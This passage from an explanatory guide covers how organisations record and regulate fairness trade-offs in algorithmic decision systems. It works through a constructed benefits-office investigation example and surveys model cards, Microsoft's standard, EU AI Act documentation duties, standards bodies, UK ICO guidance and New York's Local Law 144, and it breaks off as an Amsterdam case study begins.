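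| Options | Five ways of using the model's scores, and random selection without a model. The results below cover the four main options. The annex covers equal true positive rates and random selection. |
| Choice | We take 110 investigations away from group A claims with an 80% score and use them for group B claims with a 50% score. |
| Uncertainty | Compared with highest scores first, we expect to find 33 fewer overpayments a year. Chance alone could make that anything from 20 to 46. The 50% score for group B rests on only 100 past claims. If the true rate is between 40% and 60%, we will wrongly investigate between 60 and 82 people in group B in an average year. |
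| Gains and losses | Compared with highest scores first, we investigate 22 fewer honest people in group A and 55 more in group B. |
| Reasons: facts | We suspend rent payments during an investigation. Most households in group A have no savings, and most in group B do. |
| Reasons: value judgements | I consider a wrongful investigation about six times as bad for a household in group A, because it can lead to eviction. I value finding one overpayment as much as sparing one household in group B. |
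| Dissent | Group B's representatives object that 55 of their members will pay for the protection of 22 people in group A. Group A's representatives wanted equal false positive rates. I refused because that would mean 18 more investigations of group B claims with only a 10% chance of an overpayment. |
| Decided by | Anna Berg, director, on 12 January 2027, on advice from the developer, caseworkers, our lawyer and claimants' representatives. The elected council reviews this decision. |
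| Reopens if | Fewer than 30% of the group B claims with a 50% score turn out to contain an overpayment, or the council pays for us to continue rent during investigations. Otherwise we decide again by 1 April 2028. |

| Option | Overpayments found | Wrongly investigated, A and B | False positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 384 | 80 and 16 | 16.0% and 2.0% |
| Chosen option | 351 | 58 and 71 | 11.6% and 8.9% |
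| Equal false positive rates | 338 | 54 and 87 | 10.9% and 10.9% |
| Equal selection rates | 316 | 48 and 116 | 9.6% and 14.5% |

A reader can check the 30% limit. Suppose a share r of the group B claims with a 50% score really contain an overpayment. Each move then spares 0.2 honest people in group A, adds 1 − r in group B and finds 0.8 − r fewer overpayments. With the director's weight of six, the move is worth making only if

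6 × 0.2 ≥ (1 − r) + (0.8 − r)

which means that r must be at least 0.3.

Someone who accepts the facts but considers a wrongful investigation only three times as bad for group A should prefer the highest scores first, because these moves are justified only if the ratio is at least four. If the ratio is above eight, equal selection rates would be the best of the four options. Someone who puts equal treatment of honest people above the totals would choose equal false positive rates. A claimant in group B could also point out that the whole argument depends on suspending rent, and ask the council to stop doing so.

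### The same decision, badly recorded

Most offices would find it easier to publish something like this:

> Fairness was comprehensively assessed and an appropriate model was selected. The gap in false positive rates was reduced to under 3 percentage points. On average, fewer than one in ten honest claimants will be investigated. Stakeholders were consulted and their views taken into account. The system will be kept under review.

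Both figures are correct, but a claimant could hardly challenge anything in it.

| Wording | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "an appropriate model was selected" | The passive voice hides who decided | Name the director |
| "The gap in false positive rates was reduced" | The office reports only the measure on which its choice does well | Add the 33 overpayments it no longer finds and the 33 extra people it wrongly investigates |
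| "On average, fewer than one in ten" | The average hides group A, where the rate is 11.6% | Give each group's rate |
| "their views were taken into account" | Readers cannot tell that both groups' representatives objected | Print the objections and the answers |
| "kept under review" | Nothing specific would ever force a new decision | Give a date and a measurable limit |
| No mention of another option | Readers cannot tell that the office had a choice | Add the results of the rejected options |

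If the office investigated the highest scores first, it would wrongly investigate 7.4% of honest claimants overall, compared with 9.9% under the chosen option. Publishing only these averages would be particularly misleading, because investigating the highest scores first would look like the most lenient rule even though it is the harshest for group A.

### Model cards and how people fill them in

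An office can base its record on an existing format, the best known of which is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) introduced these short documents, which accompany trained models. In a model card, developers state what the model is for and why they chose their performance measures and threshold. They also report results for each group and for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals if possible.

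The original proposal came close to requiring a statement of trade-offs. It recommended listing all of a classifier's error rates and explaining which ones the developers had prioritised. People who run a surveillance system, for example, may care most about missing nobody, while the people it watches care about false alarms. A digital card would ideally have a slider that shows the results at other thresholds. But the format has no place to record dissent or who made each choice, and it covers one finished model rather than the models a team decided against.

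Model cards are now the usual documentation on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but many lack detail. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 cards and found that developers most often completed the section on training and least often completed those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. In a later sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially.

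In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten model cards with 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Developers wrote mostly about their models' capabilities and reliability, and neglected fairness. The researchers suspect this is partly because the original format left "ethical considerations" vague and put them near the end. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, describes the format's coverage of fairness as "encouraged but general". It proposes separate "Fairness Cards" that document how developers tested for fairness, including the settings they used and how often the model refused to answer.

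Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) report the largest count in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They used a tool to extract documentation for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. It found technical limitations for 17% of the models and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. It found no statement of intended use for any model, which probably reflects a weakness in the tool. Almost every model had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than a placeholder.

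These figures don't measure how often developers explain a trade-off. Most of the 97,940 models generate text, and few of their developers could know who would use them to make decisions about people. Still, the 211 descriptions warn form designers that a compulsory field can be filled in without telling the reader anything useful. An auditor should test a trade-off record by trying to reconstruct the choice from it, rather than by checking that every field is filled in.

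### Microsoft's standard

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022) gives the company's own teams more detailed rules. One of its fairness goals applies to systems that affect who gets resources or opportunities in fields such as finance, housing and social welfare. A team has to pick the groups to compare, including combinations of groups, and set a maximum difference between the rates at which they receive the resource. It then tests the system, tries to reduce the differences, documents any factors that justify those that remain, and publishes the remaining differences and these factors for customers.

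Setting the limit before testing is a good rule, because a team that has already seen its results can choose a limit that the system meets. But the standard's measure is the gap in selection rates, so the fairness criterion for these systems is already fixed. If the benefits office applied the same goal to investigations, it would move towards equal selection rates, which leads to more investigations of honest people than any of the other rules based on the model's scores.

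The standard warns teams that reducing differences may appear to affect performance and that "it is seldom clear how to make such trade-offs". It tells them to consult their attorney about how to identify and document these trade-offs. An attorney can keep a team within the law, but one who works for the company also has a reason to keep damaging admissions out of its files. The published information goes to customers, such as a bank that buys the system, and the standard doesn't require the bank to pass it on to loan applicants.

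A team also completes Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022). It has fields for the people the system could help or harm, the groups that need particular attention, and the effects of false positives and false negatives. Reviewers sign it and can add comments. The template has no field for rejected options or trade-offs, partly because teams first complete it before development starts, when they have no results to compare. It would work better as an inventory of choices than as a trade-off record.

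Microsoft has since revised these rules. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a redesigned standard with separate chapters for developing AI and for deploying other companies' AI. Microsoft is also introducing new templates for model, platform and application cards. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), some requirements now always apply and others depend on the situation. The 2022 documents are useful as published examples, but Microsoft's teams may no longer follow their wording.

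### The Fairness Compass and public registers

Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), two researchers at the insurer AXA, present the Fairness Compass in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*. This decision tree helps a team choose a fairness criterion and record why. Its questions include whether a policy requires equal representation, whether base rates differ between groups, and whether the recorded outcomes are reliable. The team highlights its path through the tree and gives a reason for each answer, and users can then see the path and the reasons.

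For the benefits office, suppose no policy requires equal representation, the difference in base rates is real and the labels are reliable. The next question is whether precision or the true positive rate matters more for fairness. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest precision when a flag has punitive consequences. The office would then arrive at equal precision, which it can achieve by investigating the people with the highest scores first. If the office instead attributed the difference in base rates to past discrimination and wanted to correct for it, the tree would lead to equal selection rates. That one answer changes the number of people wrongly investigated from 96 to 164, but the tree doesn't show either number.

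The suggestion about precision is also questionable. Ruf and Detyniecki want to limit the number of people wrongly suspected, but equal precision leaves the false positive rate eight times as high in group A. They stress that the tool should help people decide, not impose an answer. The tool does this well if the team adds a table of results for the branches it didn't take.

| Format | Rejected options | Results by group | Reasons | Dissent | Who decided |
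|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card, as first proposed | Other measures and thresholds | Yes, with uncertainty | For measures and thresholds | No | Only the developer's name |
| Microsoft's 2022 standard and template | No | Yes | For the differences that remain | Only as reviewers' comments | Reviewers who sign the assessment |
| Fairness Compass | Other criteria, without results | No | For every answer | No | No |

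Some governments, including the cities of Amsterdam and Helsinki, also keep public algorithm registers, online lists of the systems they use. A claimant who has never heard of the office's model is unlikely to look for its model card, but might find the model in a register. An entry that gives only the system's purpose and data would not show any trade-off, so it should link to the trade-off record.

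### Company reports on a comply-or-explain basis

Yap and Lim (2022), in *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting*, want companies to publish fairness reports much as they publish sustainability reports. Under an arrangement called "comply or explain", companies would follow the reporting rules or explain publicly why they had not, and investors and others would judge the explanation. This suits a field where even specialists disagree about the right criterion, because it doesn't force one on everybody.

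They give three reasons for such reports. Investors, customers and employees need to know whether a company risks breaking discrimination law. People who invest for ethical reasons want to know whether a company's models fit their values. And guidance on the impact assessments required by European data protection law did not mention fairness criteria. Companies disclosed little voluntarily. Microsoft's 2021 annual report had more than 100 pages but fewer than ten sentences on the risks of AI.

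A company would make four disclosures:

1. It lists every use of machine learning, with a detailed report on each system that makes predictions or decisions directly affecting individuals. Other systems belong on the list because they can be unfair too. In Boston, a smartphone app that detected potholes found more of them in wealthier neighbourhoods, where more people had smartphones.
2. It names the fairness criteria it adopted and explains why it rejected others and how it handled the trade-offs.
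3. It describes any debiasing methods, which are changes to the data, the training or the predictions that aim to make results fairer.
4. It releases its training data for inspection. A company that withholds the data has to commission an independent audit of them and publish the audit report.

The second disclosure is close to a trade-off record. For example, a company selling a test for early diabetes might equalise false negative rates and accept unequal false positive rates, because a missed case can do lasting damage while a false alarm may only mean another test. Yap and Lim would accept this choice if the company explained it. They propose rewarding whistleblowers and penalising companies that deliberately leave out a criterion without explaining why.

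Their example is the Apple Card, for which Goldman Sachs set the credit limits. An entrepreneur complained that his limit was 20 times his wife's although they filed joint tax returns, and that customer service could not explain the difference. New York's financial regulator found no breach of fair lending law but found problems with transparency and communication. Yap and Lim think a fairness report could have reduced or prevented these problems. It would at least have given the bank figures to answer the charge of bias against women, although averages for men and women could not have explained one couple's limits.

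"Comply or explain" depends on readers who can punish a poor explanation. Shareholders can sell their shares, but a rule that is legal and profitable may satisfy them even if it treats some applicants badly. A benefits office has no shareholders, so the elected council would have to judge its explanations.

### Trade secrets, privacy, gaming and lawsuits

Companies often object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Yap and Lim reply that a company can describe its debiasing methods while revealing little or nothing about the model itself. The record for the 480 investigations likewise contains no code and no list of the details that raise a score. The objection is stronger for training data, which can be expensive to collect. Yap and Lim suggest a licence that allows people to inspect the data only for fairness, but they admit that an owner might never find out if somebody trained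 a model on the data.

Privacy is a more serious problem because people can sometimes be identified even in anonymised data. Adding random changes to the data protects them but may also make a fair dataset look unfair, or the reverse. Yap and Lim therefore want companies to declare how they anonymised the data. Tables of results can expose people too. If a small district has only four honest claimants in some combination of sex, birthplace and disability, neighbours can work out from a published rate of 25% that the office investigated one of them. To avoid this, the office could publish only figures that combine several years and give the yearly ones to the auditor.

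Gaming happens when a company improves the number it reports without improving how it treats people. Researchers once reported large reductions in gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Later work found that the methods had mostly hidden the bias, which could still be recovered from the distances between words. A benefits office with spare investigators could close its gap in false positive rates by opening 112 needless cases against honest people in group B, without sparing anyone in group A. This is why Yap and Lim want companies to report the method along with the criterion, and why a record needs the number of people harmed as well as the gap.

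The last objection is that the record could help someone sue the office. If the director writes down that another rule would have spared 55 honest people in group B, their lawyer will quote her. This risk may be why Microsoft told its teams to involve an attorney, and it gives every organisation a reason to write as little as possible. But a record can also help the defence by showing that the office compared alternatives and had reasons for its choice. Shielding the record from the courts would take evidence away from the people who most need it. A better compromise is to keep the office's legal advice in a separate confidential file and leave the options, results and reasons in the record.

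### Who gets which version

| Reader | What they receive | What the office leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewers and the external auditor | The full record, with the data, the calculations and all the advice except the lawyer's | Nothing else |
| An organisation or team that uses the model | Expected errors for each group, the population the developer tested, groups too small to assess, and uses to avoid | Personal data and details of the discussion |
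| Affected people | A plain statement of the effects, the main alternative, the reason, the person responsible and the way to object | Technical terms and minor options |

The version for users matters whenever the people who act on the flags didn't build the model. Caseworkers at the benefits office should know that 80% of investigations in group A will find an overpayment, but only 63% of those in group B will, so that they don't treat a flag as proof. A neighbouring office that wants to borrow the model should know that the developer has tested it on only one population.

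Every figure in a shorter version should come from the full record. The shorter versions also have to include the error rate of the group that fares worst and the main option the office rejected, since these are the easiest things to lose in a summary. A statement for claimants could read as follows, with the real names of the groups:

> We can check 480 of the 2,000 claims we receive each year, and a computer model helps us choose them. The model makes mistakes. We will check about 12 of every 100 honest people in group A and about 9 of every 100 in group B. Under another rule, we would have checked fewer honest people, 96 a year instead of 129, but 80 of those 96 would have been in group A. Our director, Anna Berg, chose the rule we use because people in group A are more likely to lose their homes when we stop their rent during a check. If we check your claim, you can ask us why, correct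 our records and appeal. You can also ask the claimants' representatives to object to the rule itself.

Before publishing the statement, the office should show it to a few claimants and ask them which group the rule favours, who chose it and what they could do about it. If they can't answer, the office needs to rewrite the statement.

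## What regulators decide and what they leave to the team

The director wrote her record because she thought she owed claimants an explanation. A law could require such a record, and could also settle part of the choice for her. Most of the rules discussed below require an organisation to examine, document or publish something about its choice, but leave the choice to the organisation.

### Four ways to share the choice

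A regulator can require everyone to use one fairness criterion, or it can set a minimum standard that rules out the worst options and leaves the rest open. It can also require a procedure, such as an assessment before launch, or require disclosure and rely on readers to react.

| What the regulator does | A real rule | What the organisation still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes a criterion | EU insurers may not charge men and women different premiums because of their sex | Which other details affect the price |
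| Sets a floor | The EU's Race Equality Directive bans neutral-looking practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are a necessary means to a legitimate aim | Everything above the floor |
| Requires a procedure | Article 27 of the EU's AI Act makes some users of AI assess its effects on fundamental rights | The criterion, the threshold and how much harm to accept |
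| Requires disclosure | New York City makes employers publish selection rates for automated hiring tools | Whether to do anything about a gap |

The insurance rule settles a trade-off that pricing teams would otherwise have to debate. Suppose male drivers cost an insurer €600 a year on average and female drivers €400, and it insures equal numbers of both. With a single premium of €500, each woman pays €100 more than her group's average cost and each man €100 less. Insurers have had to accept that result since December 2012. They can still charge by mileage or engine size, even if men drive further in faster cars, so part of the gap in premiums may return.

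The Race Equality Directive, which also covers social security, leaves more open. If group A in the benefits office were an ethnic minority, investigating the highest scores first would put its honest members at eight times the risk of investigation, and the office would have to show that this was necessary. A court might well ask why the office had not chosen the rule that nearly closes the gap, though it finds 33 fewer overpayments. The directive sets no maximum ratio, so the office cannot know in advance exactly how large a disparity the law allows. The American 80% rule of thumb gives a number, but it applies only to selection rates.

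### What the AI Act makes a developer write down

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches many of its duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists most of the high-risk systems that make decisions about people, including those that screen job applicants, score borrowers, or help public authorities grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The Act calls the developer that puts a system on the market or into service the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer", so an office that builds a model for its own use is both.

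The provider of a high-risk AI system must keep a technical file. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the file must explain the key design choices, what the system is designed to optimise for, and "the decisions about any possible trade-off made regarding the technical solutions adopted" to meet the EU AI Act's requirements.

Lawyers could disagree about whether a choice between fairness criteria is such a trade-off. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026), the legal scholars Davis and Schwemer point out that the Act mentions fairness in its recitals but does not require it. Legislators dropped a fairness principle that the European Parliament had proposed. A provider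 could therefore argue that its choice of equal precision over equal false positive rates was not made to comply with the Act, and that it need not explain that choice.

A broader reading seems better. The Act requires providers to look for biases in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to manage risks to fundamental rights. They can hardly do either without measuring differences between groups, and choosing a measure involves a trade-off. Other items in the annex support this reading, because they require providers to list the metrics used to assess potentially discriminatory impacts and to explain why the performance metrics are appropriate.

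Even on the broader reading, the file contains less than a trade-off record.

| Part of the trade-off record | What Annex IV asks for |
|---|---|
| Options | Decisions about trade-offs, without results for the rejected options |
| Results by group | Accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used |
| Reasons | The rationale for key design choices and metrics |
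| Dissent | Nothing |
| Decision-maker | Signatures on test reports, but not the name of whoever chose the criterion |
| Reopening | A monitoring plan, but no result that would force a new decision |

A provider might satisfy the wording about trade-offs with one sentence, such as "We chose equal precision so that investigators can rely on the flags." An inspector would have to ask for the counts to learn how that choice affected honest people in group A.

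Few people can read the file. The provider keeps it for national authorities and, for some systems, for the outside bodies that certify them. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain it when their work requires it. These readers have more expertise and power than a claimant. But the deployer is entitled only to instructions for use, so an office that buys its model has to defend the results without a right to see the file. A claimant can ask the office to explain the part the system played in a serious decision about her. That might tell her why the model flagged her claim, but not which other rule the developer considered.

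### What the user's own assessment adds

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. These deployers include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. The assessment describes how the organisation will use the system and how often, which people it will affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs.

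The assessment adds information that a developer may not have. The developer could record in its file that 11.6% of honest people in group A will face an investigation, but the office knows that it stops their rent payments while it investigates. The office must also explain in the assessment how people can complain.

However, Article 27 does not require the office to compare fairness criteria. The Act suggests involving representatives of the people affected, but only in a recital. In similar cases, a deployer may also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. The office could therefore copy a description of harm that omits interrupted rent payments, because it was written for a town where investigations do not cause them.

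The office must send its results to the national authority that supervises the market. Public bodies must also enter a summary of their findings in a mostly public EU database, so a claimants' group might learn from the summary that a system exists and which harms the office expects.

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the form that deployers will have to use. It is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and plans to turn the final version into an online tool (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Small changes to the questions could matter a great deal. An office can answer "Which groups are at risk?" with a list. If it also had to report which other thresholds it had considered, and how many honest people in each group they would have affected, it would have to do something close to the developer's comparison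 of options.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an expert note for EU-funded researchers that is not official EU guidance, suggests a useful rule against averaging risks in such forms. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the note's method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, uses no numerical scores and never averages across rights. An office that finds a high risk of discrimination and a low risk to privacy therefore cannot report a medium risk overall. Forms should not average across groups of claimants either.

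### When the European duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, cites missing technical standards as one reason for the delay.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act's other rules apply |
| 15 January 2027 | Comments close on the draft assessment form |
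| 2 December 2027 | The rules for Annex III systems apply, including Article 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The director's rule for the 480 investigations starts on 1 April 2027, eight months before the AI Act could require her to assess it. European data protection law already requires an impact assessment for processing that is likely to put people at high risk, so the office would have an existing assessment to build on.

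### How a technical standard can settle a value question

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate these requirements into technical specifications. At the Commission's request, two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for high-risk AI. A provider does not have to follow them, but if it follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement.

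That presumption gives a standard much of the force of a fixed rule. A small developer could design its own bias test and defend it to an inspector, but following the standard would be cheaper and safer. If the standard compared selection rates, that comparison could become the usual European test, although no legislature had voted for it. Davis and Schwemer expect any working meaning of fairness under the Act to come from such standards, or from related duties such as non-discrimination.

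The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a version dated November 2026, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standard as under development. The draft covers bias in data and bias from design choices. Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

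That phrase leaves an important value judgement to the developer and the organisation that uses the model. If the benefits office specified equal precision, it could claim that an eightfold difference in false positive rates was not unwanted bias, even if honest claimants disagreed. The scope is only a statement that the draft includes bias of this kind, so the requirements may go further. Anyone commenting on the draft should ask whether they do.

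A draft on AI risk management, published for comment by the British standards body BSI, similarly requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider could decide that investigating 16% of honest people in one group is acceptable, as long as it wrote the limit down and kept to it.

The European Commission's review of the standards may push the committees that write them the other way. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said its criteria include leaving no room for arbitrary choices and using tests that other people can reproduce. A maximum gap of five percentage points meets these criteria more easily than an instruction to weigh an eviction against an inconvenience. A committee might therefore choose a measure because it is easy to test, and the choice would look purely technical.

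The Commission also says that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the law. But it does enforce some definitions. It rejected the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the Act's quality management rule, partly because that standard defines "risk" differently. The European Parliament and member states can formally object once a standard is published in the Official Journal, but by then developers may already be using it.

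### Who writes the standards

Campaigners dispute whether private committees should do this work at all. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, found that the European bodies dealing with AI were heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, told Euronews (2025) that standard-setting was being used for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias. *Standardised bias?*, published in *Internet Policy Review*, similarly questions whether standards bodies have the ability or the legitimacy to settle such matters.

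The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts, according to a March 2025 questionnaire. Outsiders cannot easily check either side's account, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The "independent" experts could also include consultants, and the campaigners had asked the Commission to make consultants name their clients.

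The Commission also argues that industry must play a central role because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of standards. This is a good reason to have engineers write the tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide which group should bear more errors, since knowing how to measure a false positive rate doesn't tell them what rate is acceptable. Some groups that represent other interests also take part, including consumer organisations, trade unions and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, and the EU funds some of this work.

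The rush to finish standards has made late objections less useful. In October 2025, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explained that if national members approve a draft in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC will skip the formal vote and deal with comments in the next version. That delay is reasonable for a typing error, but a disability organisation that objected to how a standard groups people could see the standard published before anyone had acted on its comment. By October 2026 the two bodies had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

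Corporate Europe Observatory complained about secrecy in the standard-setting process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a letter of 30 April 2026, the Ombudsman noted that the EU's highest court had found an overriding public interest in publishing finished standards, but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants.

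In its decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards' substance. It still encouraged the Commission to press for more open procedures and made several suggestions. Two days later, it announced the decision under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman can only recommend, so the Commission decides how far to follow it. Publishing the names and employers of committee members would help expose conflicts of interest. But to understand a choice between measures of bias, an equality body would also need to see which alternatives the committee rejected and why.

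### The British steps for managing a trade-off

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, does give unusually direct advice about trade-offs. ICO's *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* names the conflict between statistical accuracy and avoiding discrimination as one example, and asks organisations to take these steps:

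1. **Identify** trade-offs when designing or buying a system, and assess their effects on people.
2. **Reduce** the need for them with technical methods that take a proportionate effort.
3. **Assign accountability** for the final decision, with an independent approval process.
4. **Explain** the trade-offs, where appropriate, to the people affected or to staff who review the system's results.
5. **Review** them regularly, taking into account the views of the people whose data the system uses.

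The organisation should document all of this well enough for an auditor to check, including why it rejected particular technical approaches and how it set priorities. This comes closer to a trade-off record than Annex IV does. The ICO also tells senior managers that they cannot delegate these issues to engineers, and that a value they cannot measure still needs a justification. For instance, the director would still have to consider evictions in her reasoning even though the developer had no figure for them.

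The guidance does not require results by group for every rejected option, and the words "where appropriate" let the organisation decide whether to tell claimants about the trade-off. Most of the steps are things an organisation "should" do, though the ICO uses "must" for some related duties, such as consulting the ICO before going ahead with a high risk that the organisation cannot sufficiently reduce.

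The chapter's latest listed update is from March 2023, before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed British data protection law. According to a banner on the page, the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. The five steps are still sensible, but an organisation should check specific legal points against the current law.

The ICO expects buyers to evaluate a system's trade-offs independently and to look for another product if they cannot tell whether the system would be lawful. This puts much of the burden on the organisation that uses the model. A supplier might also become legally responsible as a "controller" of personal data if it decides what the model predicts or how to trade false positives against false negatives, but the ICO left that question to future guidance.

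*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, found that the large companies that develop AI have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use it. These organisations often have less power and money, and are not in the best position to spot a risk or prevent harm. The committee called for whoever can best prevent the harm to be held responsible, and for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

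This finding is compatible with giving the benefits director the final say on the criterion. The supplier should answer for the result if it trained its model on labels from one heavily inspected district and did not tell the office, but the director should answer for it if the supplier reported error rates honestly and she chose the harshest rule. A contract that makes the office liable in both cases gives the supplier little reason to look for problems in its training labels.

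### New York's published ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that employers use to screen applicants or employees. An independent auditor has to test the tool each year, and the employer has to publish a summary. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

The law prescribes the measure. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. For a tool that scores them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires these comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 complies.

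Fixing the measure makes different tools easier to compare, but it also fixes what the summary leaves out. Suppose a tool screens 1,500 applicants.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Selected | 200 (20%) | 90 (18%) |
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 150 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 180 (60%) | 60 (40%) |

The published ratio would be a reassuring 0.9 (18/20), even though a qualified man is one and a half times as likely to get through as an equally qualified woman. One reason to prescribe selection rates is that an employer may not know which of the people it never interviewed were qualified. To detect this disparity, a city could require employers to assess a random sample of rejected applicants.

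Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An applicant who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

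The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The low number of reports is therefore better evidence about the law's scope and enforcement than about whether publishing a ratio makes hiring fairer.

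### Federal retreat and Colorado's law

A poor ratio matters more if somebody can use it in a discrimination case, and American federal agencies have become less likely to bring such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which cover unintended discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then closed complaints that rested only on disparate impact, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. The rule removing it from federal credit regulation has applied since July 2026.

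None of these steps repealed the employment statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991, and workers can still sue. But an agency can demand a company's data before it decides whether there is a case, while a rejected applicant usually has to file a lawsuit first. So employers now face less practical risk when they choose a rule with a large gap, even where the law has not changed.

Colorado tried to fill part of this gap in 2024 with a broader state law that would require developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers would have to tell users about known risks, and users would have to carry out impact assessments. Because "reasonable care" doesn't specify a fairness criterion, a company would have to justify its own and might learn only in an enforcement case whether the justification was good enough. Legislators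 postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. A company should check for later amendments before relying on the 2024 text.

### Fixed criteria or local discretion

When local offices choose their own fairness criteria, a claimant's risk of investigation can depend on where she lives. Suppose two neighbouring benefits offices receive identical claims. One investigates the highest scores first, and the other equalises false positive rates. An honest person in group A has a 16% chance of being investigated in the first town and a 10.9% chance in the second, even if both directors consulted widely and kept excellent records. One national criterion would remove that difference. It would also stop a director with a savings target from choosing the rule that helps her meet it, and an inspector could check it with simple arithmetic.

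A fixed criterion does harm when lawmakers apply it to systems with different purposes. Equal true positive rates suit a programme that looks for families who need help, but in a fraud system they do not limit how many honest people in either group face an investigation. The trade-off also depends on the data. Equal false positive rates require a large sacrifice in the constructed office, but would require almost none in an office whose groups have similar base rates. Once an organisation has met the legal requirement, its managers may see no reason to look at anything else.

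The case for a single fairness criterion is strongest when the decision and the harm from getting it wrong are similar everywhere, and the organisations making the decision benefit from being harsh. Insurance premiums come close to meeting these conditions. A national housing benefit might too, and a parliament could reasonably choose one rule for every office after seeing what the alternatives would do. The case is weaker for hiring tools, because hiring surgeons and hiring shop assistants have much less in common.

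Where those conditions do not hold, the regulator should leave the criterion and the threshold to an accountable local body but specify what that body must report. Every office would publish each group's false positive rate, precision and number of people wrongly investigated, for both the chosen rule and the main alternative. That would let claimants compare towns without forcing every town to make the same trade-off. New York's experience suggests that the regulator should also decide which systems the reporting duty covers and look for organisations that have published nothing.

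Even a good fixed rule needs a review date. A legal fairness criterion could expire after perhaps three years, much like the emergency change to the American lung allocation rule, so that lawmakers would have to look at the results for each group before renewing it.

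## A complete case: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for closer investigation. The city tested it for bias, asked claimants' representatives for advice and later gave journalists the model and its results, so outsiders can follow nearly every step. The project failed even though Amsterdam did most of what specialists in responsible AI recommend.

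### What the model did

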